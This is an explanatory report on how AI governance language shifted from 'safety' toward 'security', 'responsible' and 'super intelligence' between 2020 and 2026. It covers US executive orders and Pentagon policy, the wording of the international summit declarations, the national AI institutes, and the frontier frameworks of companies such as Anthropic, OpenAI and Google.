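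In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, issued a new AI strategy. ClearanceJobs, a careers site for people with security clearances, reports that it emphasised speed and experimentation and pushed the armed forces to think of themselves as "AI-first". Hegseth kept the phrase "Responsible AI" but attached new demands to it. He ruled out models tuned to serve diversity policies or other social ideology, and objected to suppliers' usage policies that prevented lawful military uses. He gave procurement officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts.

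In 2020, the department's rules on "responsible" AI mainly limited what its own people could do with AI, but in 2026 they also limited what suppliers could forbid the department to do. The meaning of "bias" changed too, from something that might harm people to a political slant that a developer might have put into a model, much as it had in NIST's partner agreement. The contract terms would have had the same practical effect under any other heading, because officials had to write them and companies had to decide whether to sign.

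The strategy also affected reviews. Lopez covered Hegseth's announcement for the department in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The team in the title could waive internal requirements that slowed AI projects, but not requirements set by statute. A review that existed only in Pentagon policy was therefore easier to remove than one required by statute, whatever the policy was called.

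### The national security memorandum of June 2026

In October 2024, Biden signed NSM-25, a memorandum on AI in national security. A framework issued with it banned some uses, such as removing human involvement from decisions critical to a president's use of nuclear weapons. For uses it called "high-impact", the framework required risk assessments, testing and oversight similar to those in M-24-10. Biden's officials had therefore already used the term for military and intelligence agencies before the Trump administration applied it to civilian ones.

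Trump rescinded Biden's NSM-25 in June 2026 and replaced it with his own memorandum. The White House's official summary, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, says NSM-25 imposed "ideological mandates" and encouraged dependence on single suppliers. Under the new memorandum, agencies must quickly adopt the most advanced models from several companies and make sure that no company can, without permission, disable or alter a system the armed forces depend on.

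The official summary doesn't mention the high-impact category or the assessments that went with it. The framework rested on NSM-25, so those duties lost their basis when Trump rescinded that memorandum, unless the new one restores some of them in other words. The summary does name three things the national security agencies will "never" use AI for: censoring free speech, embedding ideological bias, and unlawful surveillance of Americans. The list doesn't include nuclear weapons, and the pledge on surveillance adds no new legal limit because it covers only what was already illegal.

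Officials must now review important guidance every year to keep up with the technology. Trump also ordered an updated directive on autonomous weapons, and until Hegseth issues one, the senior reviews in the 2023 version continue to apply. The new directive could weaken or drop those reviews, but a law that Congress passed in 2023 requires the department to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive and explain why.

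The summary's adjectives are a poor guide to whether the rules have changed, and on their own might suggest that most of the old policy is intact. Trump's officials still promise "responsible use" and want systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable", with clear lines of accountability. Those qualities are close to the "reliable", "governable" and "responsible" of 2020, though nothing in the summary corresponds to "equitable" in its original sense. Whether an official still has to assess a system before using it matters more than the adjectives, and the summary doesn't settle this for many uses outside autonomous weapons.

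### The order on "super intelligence"

Trump announced the change from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence", or SI, at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026. Axios reported that official documents would use the new term (Walker, 2026, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*). A week later he signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). The heads of several AI companies signed an accord with the White House the same day.

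The order has little legal effect. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that departments must use the new term in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, to the "maximum extent permitted by law". Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old term. "Super intelligence" covers whatever the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act already defines as AI, roughly any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set, so a simple program that predicts late tax returns could qualify.

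This is why the safety institute that became CAISSI kept the same tasks, and why the fraud detector remains subject to M-25-21, which OMB issued long before the order. An agency may now call the program SI on its website, but it still has to test the program.

Trump's main reason for the change was that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. Lawler quotes him saying that super intelligence is "not a hoax, in fact it's the exact opposite". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the White House added that the old name implies these tools merely copy human thinking. The computer scientist John McCarthy had used "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop, when there was very little technology to describe. The administration also presented the new term as a sign of its commitment to developing the technology faster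 than America's rivals.

The complaint about the old name has some basis. "Artificial" can mean either "made by people" or "fake", and a program that proves new theorems isn't fake. But "super" causes a worse problem, because researchers already use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human abilities. Jason Blazakis makes this objection in Talking Points Memo's *Trump's Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Optimists expect superintelligence to bring enormous progress, while others fear that it could escape human control and cause extinction. Blazakis argues that Trump has entered that dispute, whatever he meant by the name. At the least, officials who want to warn about superintelligence in the older sense will now have to explain that they don't mean AI in general.

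Wiley is concerned that a business may have to match two vocabularies when it deals with the federal government, because international standards, state laws and companies' compliance programmes all use the term "AI". This is only an inconvenience for now, but it could become a legal problem if "AI" and the federal term ever acquire different definitions.

The change has little public support. In a YouGov poll, 53% of respondents considered "artificial intelligence" the better term and 9% preferred "super intelligence", according to Lawler. The same week, Trump asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to the first, Stanciuc reports. The YouGov result is much better evidence of what Americans think, because Trump's followers chose to vote and could not vote for the existing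 name.

Trump later wrote that people who refused to adopt the new term would be "THE ENEMY!", as Blazakis recounts. But the order binds only executive departments, so anyone else can keep saying "AI". Some company representatives told Axios that they planned to say "SI" when meeting the president or working with the government, while others doubted that the term would catch on elsewhere.

### The draft definition

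One part of the order could have larger consequences. It gave Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a legal definition of super intelligence, including possible changes to the existing statutory definition of AI. No draft was publicly known by 5 December. Kratsios may have submitted one privately, since he was not required to publish it, or he may be late.

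Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, points out that the change of terminology can't alter existing AI regulation without legislation from Congress. If Congress only replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and kept the definition, lawyers would have many documents to update, but little else would change.

A narrower definition could remove legal duties from most ordinary AI. This could happen if Congress reserved the term for systems that exceed human abilities, as researchers do, and then used it throughout the statutes. The fraud detector would probably be one of the systems no longer covered, since it might be a fairly simple statistical model. Wiley expects proposals to cover several related laws, so this is a practical possibility, though there is no sign yet that Kratsios wants it.

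The effect would depend largely on which definition Congress changed, because federal law has more than one. The order relies on the definition in the 2020 initiative act. M-25-21 uses one from a defence law passed in 2018, and OMB adds that no system is "too simple" to qualify. Congress could therefore rewrite the 2020 definition completely without changing which rules apply to the fraud detector.

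### The Pentagon's Super Intelligence Office

On 13 November 2026 the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office. The office supplies AI tools to the armed forces and oversees the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence and helps commanders direct operations. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) describes a new logo, a new web address and an "SI-First" military, whereas January's strategy had called for an AI-first one. It reports that existing programmes, partnerships and invitations to suppliers would continue "uninterrupted".

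The office's head, Cameron Stanley, called the new name "a clear signal" of the department's direction. But the department had already chosen that direction. GovCIO Media's *DOW Restructures AI Enterprise to Accelerate Battlefield Innovation* reported on a reorganisation of its AI work after the January strategy, when the office still had its old name. (The Pentagon has a new name of its own, the Department of War, which also needs an act of Congress to become its formal legal name.)

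At about the same time, officials redesigning the office's website removed most of the information about who works there. By late November the site listed only Stanley and his deputy, and Vincent could not get the Pentagon to confirm who was running Maven. An anonymous source told her that the colonel appointed to run it no longer held the job and that several other senior posts were empty.

Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official who now runs an AI start-up, accepted that new teams reorganise but said that who is in charge of Maven "isn't a minor detail". He is right, particularly since the 2020 principles and Trump's own memorandum both promise clear accountability for military AI. The order on super intelligence didn't require the Pentagon to remove names from a website. But the new term gave officials a reason to rebuild the site, and readers watching the logo could easily miss what had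 been removed from the leadership page.

### Two questions to ask about a new word

A new term changes a legal rule if it is defined and someone must act when a system meets the definition. OMB's memorandum defines "high-impact AI" and requires agencies to test any system that fits the definition or stop using it. The same memorandum does not define "trustworthy". "Super intelligence" has a definition, borrowed from the old term, but the only duty attached to it is to write it down so far.

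The test also works on older documents. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI did not define "safe", "secure" or "trustworthy", the three adjectives in its title. Its reporting duties for companies depended on a much less familiar term, "dual-use foundation model". The order's definitions were therefore a better guide to its legal effect than its title.

Each version of a document has to be checked separately, because a duty can disappear while the term stays. The Pentagon still talks about responsible AI, and a future OMB director could keep the term "high-impact AI" but cut half of the safeguards it requires. Claimants would then have less protection from a fraud detector that was still labeled high-impact.

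## Did other governments and the international summits drop "safety" too?

The international AI summits dropped the word "safety", but most other governments kept using it. The 2023 Bletchley Park summit declaration contains fifteen words beginning with "safe", while the 2026 New Delhi declaration contains none. The network of national AI safety institutes also removed "safety" from its name in December 2025. But Australia had announced a new AI Safety Institute two weeks earlier, the EU had written a "Safety and Security" chapter for the makers of the largest models, and China had published two versions of an AI Safety Governance Framework.

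### Counting words in four declarations

Each host gave its summit a different name. Britain held the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, South Korea and Britain co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, France held the AI Action Summit in February 2025, and India held the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Each summit produced a declaration short enough to count the words by hand.

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) has about 1,135 words, excluding its title and list of countries. Fifteen of them begin with "safe", a rate of 13.2 per thousand words. The table repeats this calculation for the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024), the Paris statement on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), and the New Delhi declaration from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026). Raw counts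 are in brackets.

| Summit | Words | safe- | secur- | trust- | responsib- |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 1,135 | 13.2 (15) | 0.9 (1) | 2.6 (3) | 3.5 (4) |
| Seoul, 2024 | 682 | 19.1 (13) | 2.9 (2) | 2.9 (2) | 1.5 (1) |
| Paris, 2025 | 796 | 7.5 (6) | 2.5 (2) | 5.0 (4) | 0 |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 916 | 0 | 4.4 (4) | 5.5 (5) | 0 |

The fall in "safe" after Seoul is large, but the smaller differences mean little because in texts this short, one extra word changes the rate by about a point. The only "secur-" word counted in the Bletchley declaration is in "food security". The more relevant "cybersecurity" isn't counted because it begins with "cyber".

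The peak at Seoul is also misleading. Four of the thirteen words counted there are in names or titles, such as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and a fifth is "safeguards". Without names and "safeguards", the rates for Seoul and Bletchley are almost the same, at 11.7 and 12.3.

A count also can't show what people meant by a word. The Bletchley Declaration tied "safety" to particular dangers: deliberate misuse, problems of control, and "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from models whose abilities nobody fully understood. In the Paris statement, "safe" was mostly one adjective in a list ("ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy") or part of praise for the earlier summits.

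Words beginning with "risk" give a better idea of when the subject changed. They appear eighteen times in the Bletchley declaration, four times in the Seoul declaration, once in the Paris statement and not at all in the New Delhi declaration. So the Seoul declaration already said less about danger, although eight of its nine paragraphs used "safe" or "safety". It made safety one of three goals, with innovation and inclusivity.

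The 2026 New Delhi declaration repeated a phrase from the 2023 Bletchley declaration in a weaker form. Bletchley called "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" especially urgent, while New Delhi noted that deepening understanding of AI's "potential security aspects" remained important. The New Delhi declaration also recognised the importance of security in AI systems, which is the narrower sense of AI security, and supported voluntary measures led by industry, using the word "voluntary" ten times in all.

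The signatories also changed, which makes the comparison less exact. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed at Bletchley, and New Zealand joined a year later. Only ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul leaders' declaration, and China and India did not. The Canadian copy of the Paris statement lists 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission. In New Delhi, the EU, a UN agricultural fund and 90 countries signed, including China, Russia, Iran, Britain and the United States.

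The New Delhi drafters may have removed "safe" because of the United States, where the government had changed since the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI in 2024. That resolution passed without a vote, so the word was evidently acceptable to nearly every country then. This makes it less likely that "safe" was removed just because a larger group usually agrees on less. India is also unlikely to have objected to the word, since it had announced its own AI Safety Institute a year before the summit. This is a guess, because the negotiations were private, and India's interest in access, skills and economic growth may have been enough reason to leave safety out.

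### Why Britain and the United States refused to sign in Paris

Neither government is known to have refused to sign because of the word "safe". The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes a British spokesperson who said Britain agreed with much of the text, but that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough to address "harder questions around national security". In July a minister, Baroness Twycross, gave the same reasons in a letter to a member of the House of Lords, and added that Britain had signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit (Twycross, 2025).

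This fits with Peter Kyle's renaming of Britain's AI Safety Institute three days after the summit ended. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC that it was hard to "pinpoint what exactly in that statement the government disagrees with". The statement's signatories had promised little on any subject, so the government's insistence on practical clarity was odd.

The United States gave no official reason, according to the Law Gazette, a magazine for British solicitors. The Americans reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Safety wasn't among those reported objections, but the vice-president, JD Vance, said in his speech to the summit that he was "not here this morning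 to talk about AI safety" but to talk about "AI opportunity", according to the transcript in The Spectator.

People who worried most about safety also disliked the statement. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 open letter on pausing AI, urged countries not to sign because it found the text vague and unambitious. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity". A government's refusal to sign in Paris is therefore poor evidence of its views on AI safety.

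Downing Street denied that Britain was following the Trump administration. UKAI, a British trade body, had welcomed the refusal partly because it would preserve opportunities to work with American partners. A year later both countries signed in New Delhi, although that declaration doesn't contain the phrase "national security" and covers global governance even less than the Paris one did. If those gaps were why Britain refused in 2025, it had at least as much reason to refuse in 2026. Britain made the same choice as America both times, which fits the suspicion that it was following the Trump administration. But governments also sign such texts to please the host, so two matching choices don't prove it.

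The official documents in Paris still mentioned AI safety, although CSIS also concluded that the concept seemed to have vanished from them. The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on AI safety, and promised to keep addressing AI's risks to reliable information. But the documents no longer discussed catastrophic harm or loss of control. Those subjects came up instead at some of the roughly 100 side events around the summit, and in the first *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio and more than a hundred others had published the week before.

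### A network for "measurement, evaluation and science"

At Seoul, the leaders had also promised to encourage links between their safety institutes, and attached to their declaration the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), published by the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea. The institutes acted on the statement that November by launching the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. Its members came from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

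In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its founding purpose is set out in ISED's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), from Canada's industry ministry. The new one appears in the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* and in the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*:

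| Subject | Founding statement, November 2024 | After the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Advance AI safety, help people understand the risks of advanced AI, and suggest ways to minimise harm | Build internationally recognised ways to measure and evaluate advanced AI |
| Research | The risks and capabilities of advanced systems | Methods of measurement that keep pace with the technology |
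| Testing | Shared best practices, joint tests and exchanges of results | Shared best practices, with more detailed documents planned for 2026 |
| Inclusion | Work with countries at every level of development | Test systems in different languages and cultures |
| Expected benefits | Less harm, and wider access to AI's benefits | Public trust, adoption, jobs and business opportunities |
| Members | Ten | The same ten |

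The network's founding statement contains "safety" fifteen times and ends with a hope that "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI benefits all of humanity". The British press release on the renaming contains "safety" only in the network's old name, and doesn't contain "risk" or "harm". It does contain "trust", and Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said the network's mission was to make trust "the foundation of progress".

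The British government attributed the new name to the network's "long-term priorities" and the speed of AI development. Those reasons explain an interest in better measurement, but not the removal of "safety". Trade journalists noticed the removal immediately, and MLex titled its report *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025).

A more ordinary reason may be that the British and American members no longer called themselves safety institutes, and some members never had. Even the founding statement referred to "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices", since the European Commission, for example, took part through its own staff. A network of "safety institutes" led by an AI Security Institute would have needed constant explanation. But the members could have solved that by calling it a network *for* AI safety, so the practical problem doesn't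 fully explain their choice.

The clearest sign that the work has changed is a disagreement the AI Security Institute reported from San Diego. Some evaluators begin with a "risk model", an account of how the ability they are measuring could lead to real harm. For example, a tester might list the steps towards a biological weapon and check which of them a chatbot makes easier. Participants disagreed about whether every evaluation should use a risk model, because some tests, such as public benchmarks, don't measure risk. In 2024, the members had said that understanding risks was one of their institutes' main purposes.

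Much of what the network's members did agree on would apply to any kind of testing, whether of a model's arithmetic or of its ability to help with weapons. They agreed that evaluators should decide beforehand what they want to find out, publish enough detail for others to repeat the test, report uncertainty, and write conclusions that policymakers can understand. Testing for danger no longer defined the network's work but was still part of it. Members discussed how much to publish about "concerning capabilities" and noted that safeguards may work differently in other languages.

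NIST described the American institute's role more bluntly, saying in February 2026 that it would use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement. That follows from Howard Lutnick's June 2025 instructions, which included opposing burdensome foreign regulation. Britain had meanwhile become the network's coordinator. The members met again in Seoul in 2026, alongside a large machine learning conference, and the AI Security Institute listed the same ten members.

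### Institutes that kept the word

The British and American changes don't seem to have started a trend among the network's other members. Australia, a member, announced a safety institute in November 2025, nine months after Britain dropped the word "safety". India, which isn't a member, had announced its own that January.

| Country | Name at founding | Founded or announced | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
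| Japan | AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Develops evaluation methods and guidance, within a public information technology agency |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | Carries out research; the government gave the role to an existing university centre |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Studies the risks of advanced AI and ways to reduce them |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Evaluates AI and researches its risks, within a public electronics institute |
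| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | January 2025 | Coordinates research among universities and other partners |
| France | National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI (INESIA) | January 2025 | Brings together existing state bodies that test and study AI |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute | November 2025 | Tests new AI systems and advises ministers and regulators on harms |

The institutes share an English name, but they don't all mean the same thing by "safety". In a 2024 guide to evaluating "AI safety", Japan's institute defined the term to include fairness, privacy, security and transparency, which is close to what Europeans call trustworthy AI. In Japanese, the institute uses the borrowed English word *sēfuti* for this broad sense and the ordinary word *anzensei* for safety in the narrower sense. A recruitment program that marks down women would therefore be a safety problem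 in Japan, as it was in Britain in 2023.

Singapore also mixes "trust" and "safety", since the university centre that became its AI Safety Institute kept the name Digital Trust Centre. South Korea's main AI law, which came into force in January 2026, has "trust" in its title and gives the country's safety institute a legal basis. The American and British institutes had no such statute.

An English translator could fairly call France's institute, INESIA, either a safety or a security institute, because the *sécurité* in its name can mean both. French also has *sûreté*, but that doesn't settle the matter, because the nuclear industry uses it for safety and airports use it for security. The institute looks like an early example of the British change partly because one of the two bodies that oversee it is the government's secretariat for defence and national security. The French government announced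 it two weeks before Kyle spoke in Munich, so it wasn't copying Britain.

Canada's institute is abbreviated CAISI. The American institute had the same initials from June 2025, when it removed "safety" from its name, until autumn 2026.

### "Trustworthy" and "safety" in EU law

The EU has kept "trustworthy" as its general word and added "safety and security" for the most powerful models. The first article of its AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists promoting "human-centric and trustworthy" AI among the law's purposes, alongside protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. The preamble refers to the seven requirements that the Commission's expert group drew up in 2019.

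The Act does not define "trustworthy", although its article on definitions has 68 entries. The duties depend on other terms, above all "high-risk". Recruitment software is listed as high-risk, so the maker of the program that marks down women has to examine its training data for bias. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the duties for high-risk systems but did not propose any change to "trustworthy".

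The important term for general-purpose models is "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the main threshold in Biden's executive order. Developers of these models have to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attackers.

In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice to help developers meet their duties. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and "Safety and Security". The last one applies only to models with systemic risk, and names four dangers that developers must always consider:

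- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of human control
- cyber attacks
- harmful manipulation of people

That list closely resembles the British institute's work after its renaming. But European developers also have to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, so the code doesn't exclude large-scale discrimination the way Kyle excluded bias. "Security" in the code mainly means protecting the model itself, for example from thieves or dishonest employees who want its weights.

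Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties in the Act bind companies anyway. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the "Safety and Security" chapter, while Meta refused to sign any of it. A company could thus accept "safety" in Europe without the rest of the code, which would have been difficult with a single promise to be trustworthy.

European politicians' language has been less consistent than their laws. CSIS noted that when President Emmanuel Macron described the European model in Paris, he spoke of intellectual property, creativity and the protection of children rather than fundamental rights, safety or trustworthiness, on which the Commission had based its approach since 2020. His speech did not change the AI Act, and the Commission published the "Safety and Security" chapter five months later.

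### China's frameworks and their English titles

China's main AI documents don't show a comparable move from "safety" to "security", partly because the Chinese word *anquan* means both. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, which aimed for China to be able to assess and control AI *anquan* by 2025. The best-known English translation uses "security assessment", although "safety assessment" would be just as faithful to the Chinese. An English reader could think the first was about foreign spies and the second about faulty machines.

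By 2024, Chinese officials were choosing the English word themselves. That September, a national standards committee published its *AI Safety Governance Framework* with an English version. The committee translated the Chinese word *anquan* as "safety" in the framework's title but as "security" in its own English name, which describes it as a committee on cybersecurity.

Both translations are acceptable, and Chinese officials and engineers tend to choose the English word according to the whole phrase. Zhao, the Wuhan researcher who wants separate Chinese words for the two ideas, gives examples from national standards for cars. The standard on "functional *anquan*" covers faults in a car's electronics and corresponds to an international standard on functional safety. Three others, on "information *anquan*", have "cybersecurity" in their English titles. No older engineering standard settles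 how to translate "AI *anquan*", so translators have more freedom.

The framework covers more than either English word suggests. It addresses biased models, leaked data, attacks on AI systems, help with weapons and crime, and future systems that might escape human control. Both the recruitment program and the theft of model weights would fall under it. It gives developers and users guidance rather than new legal duties, although China has separate binding rules for services such as chatbots.

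The committee published a second version in September 2025 and kept the same title in both languages. The new version added a principle of trustworthy use and the prevention of loss of control, and gave more attention to grading risks by severity. The Chinese authorities expanded what they said about loss of control without changing the title, in the same year that Lutnick left loss of control off his list of tasks for the American institute.

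China has also created a counterpart to the foreign safety institutes, announced around the time of the Paris summit. CSIS notes that it works somewhat differently from the British and American ones. It is a network of existing research organisations. Its English name is the China AI Safety and Development Association, but "development" comes first in the Chinese name.

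## How did AI companies change the words in their own documents?

AI companies made several of the largest changes to their commitments without renaming the documents. Google still has its "AI Principles", but in February 2025 it removed the list of applications it would not pursue. Anthropic kept the title "Responsible Scaling Policy" in February 2026 when it dropped its promise to stop training models if its safeguards fell behind. OpenAI used the word "safety" far more often than before in its public writing, but took "safely" out of the mission statement in its tax filings.

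### Google's list of banned uses

Google published its AI Principles in June 2018, after thousands of its employees had protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage. Seven objectives came first, including avoiding unfair bias and building and testing for safety. Google then named four kinds of application it would not pursue:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm
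- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- technologies whose purpose contravenes "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights"

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced both of its 2018 lists with three principles: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. Safety research, privacy and the avoidance of unfair bias all appear under "responsible development". Under the same heading, Google promises "appropriate" human oversight to keep its work in line with principles of international law and human rights, whereas in 2018 it ruled out any technology whose purpose contravened them. The new principles no longer mention weapons or surveillance.

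Google executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis explained the change in a blog post. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology since 2018, that countries were competing to lead in it, and that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments that share democratic values to build AI that, among other things, "supports national security". Human Rights Watch objected that Google was abandoning its own red lines. Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's ethical AI team, told Bloomberg that the company would probably now work on technology that can kill people.

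The old list was less strict than it looked. Google had said in 2018 that it would keep working with the armed forces in areas such as cyber security and training, and the item on overall harm allowed exceptions where the benefits far outweighed the risks. But the item on weapons was definite enough for employees to quote back at their managers. The executives' point about general-purpose technology explains why a list of banned products had become harder to apply, but not why Google could no longer rule out building weapons.

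OpenAI had made a similar but smaller change a year earlier. In January 2024 it removed "military and warfare" from its list of banned uses, The Intercept reported, but still barred customers from using its models to develop weapons or harm people. OpenAI said it wanted clearer, more universal rules, and that some national security work fitted its mission. An army could now use the models for paperwork or cyber defence without breaking the rules.

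### "Responsible AI" at Microsoft and Meta

Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard is one of the most detailed company documents to use the word "responsible". The June 2022 version sets 17 goals under six headings: accountability, transparency, fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, and inclusiveness. Each goal comes with tasks for the product team. A team building a recruitment program, for example, has to look for differences in outcomes between demographic groups and try to reduce them. Like NIST, Microsoft puts this work under fairness rather than safety.

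In February 2025 Microsoft added a Frontier Governance Framework for its most capable models. It covers weapons, cyber attacks and advanced autonomy, which Microsoft describes as risks to national security and large-scale public safety. The framework didn't replace the Standard, so Microsoft now uses "responsible" for the broad list of harms, including unfairness, and "frontier" for the extreme ones.

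Meta also used "responsible AI" as its general term, and had a team by that name from 2019. In November 2023 it broke up the team and moved most of the members to its generative AI group, as The Information first reported. Meta said the move would bring them closer to product development, and that it would continue to invest in "safe and responsible AI development". Critics said Meta was removing its internal checks while hurrying to release new models.

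Both readings are plausible, because specialists who work beside engineers can fix problems earlier but also report to managers who want to ship the product. Meta kept the phrase but gave up the separate team, so its organisation changed more than its vocabulary. Its later Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, has neither "responsible" nor "safety" in its title.

### The common form of framework after Seoul

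Meta and Microsoft both published their frontier frameworks in February 2025 because of a promise they had made the previous May. At the Seoul summit, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each company agreed to publish a framework by the next summit, in Paris, which would explain how it would:

1. assess the risks of a model before and during training, and before release
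2. set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" without adequate safeguards
3. choose safeguards to keep the risks below those thresholds
4. respond if a model reached a threshold anyway

The companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds.

This pattern came from the companies themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks of this kind in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed a few days before the Seoul summit. By signing the commitments, firms from South Korea to the United Arab Emirates agreed to do the same. By March 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, according to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

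| Company | Title | First published | Main dangers in that version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | Catastrophic misuse, such as help with biological weapons, and models that act autonomously |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | Weapons, cyber attacks, persuasion and autonomy |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | Biological threats, cyber attacks, autonomy and automated AI research |
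| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | February 2025 | Cyber attacks, and chemical and biological weapons |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | February 2025 | Weapons, cyber attacks and advanced autonomy |

All five companies wrote or kept their frameworks under a pledge with "safety" in its name, but only one framework has "safety" in its title. The frameworks' contents are much more alike than their titles. None treats discrimination as a main danger, so the frameworks match the British institute's remit after its renaming better than its original 2023 remit.

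The commitments let companies set their own thresholds, so two companies could make the same pledge with very different thresholds. Meta set a high one, saying it would stop development only if a model would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes it had described. A model that only matched tools available elsewhere might not count. Meta, which was giving away the weights of its main models at the time, argued that a framework should also consider the benefits of open release.

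### Two frameworks rewritten under the same titles

OpenAI published a second version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The new version removed persuasion (a model's power to change people's beliefs) from the dangers that could hold up a release. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through other policies, including its ban on using its products for political campaigning. At about the same time, however, the British institute included persuasion in its new research agenda, under "human influence".

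The second version also allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the decision publicly, and to keep its own protections stronger than the competitor's. Critics expected the clause to encourage a race to the bottom. OpenAI argues that holding back has less benefit once another company has released a dangerous system. That is true of some risks but not all, because a second dangerous model can still do additional harm.

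Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, of 24 February 2026, dropped a unilateral promise made in earlier versions. Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risks acceptably low, and to pause if necessary. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and puts some of the most demanding safeguards on the second list. Anthropic said it would delay development if it believed both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

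Anthropic reasoned that if it paused and less careful developers did not, the world might become less safe. It also said that the science of measuring dangerous capabilities was less clear-cut than it had hoped, and that governments had not acted as it had expected in 2023. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

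In return, Anthropic promised regular public risk reports, outside review of some of them, and a published list of safety goals. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, welcomed the transparency but told *TIME* that without firm thresholds, danger could build up slowly without ever setting off an alarm. The new reports would help outsiders judge whether a model is dangerous, but they don't oblige Anthropic to stop if it is. Version 3.0 is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, in which Anthropic had promised not to develop a model whose risks it can't control.

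The titles alone don't show these changes. In Anthropic's policy, "responsible" still describes the company's conduct, but its meaning has changed from stopping to reporting and, in some circumstances, delaying.

These frameworks are no longer purely voluntary. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. Each company still decides most of what its framework contains. A developer can therefore weaken a promise if it explains the change publicly, but it can be fined for breaking a promise that remains in the text.

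### "Safely" in OpenAI's mission

In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI said its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity", and that it would try to build AI that was "safe and beneficial". It also made an unusual promise to stop competing and start helping if another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building artificial general intelligence first.

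As a non-profit, OpenAI also had to describe its mission each year on an American tax form. For 2022 and 2023, it said that it aimed to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". For 2024, it said only that its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies non-profits at Tufts University, pointed out the deletion in *The Conversation* in February 2026 and saw it as a warning that the company might put profit before safety.

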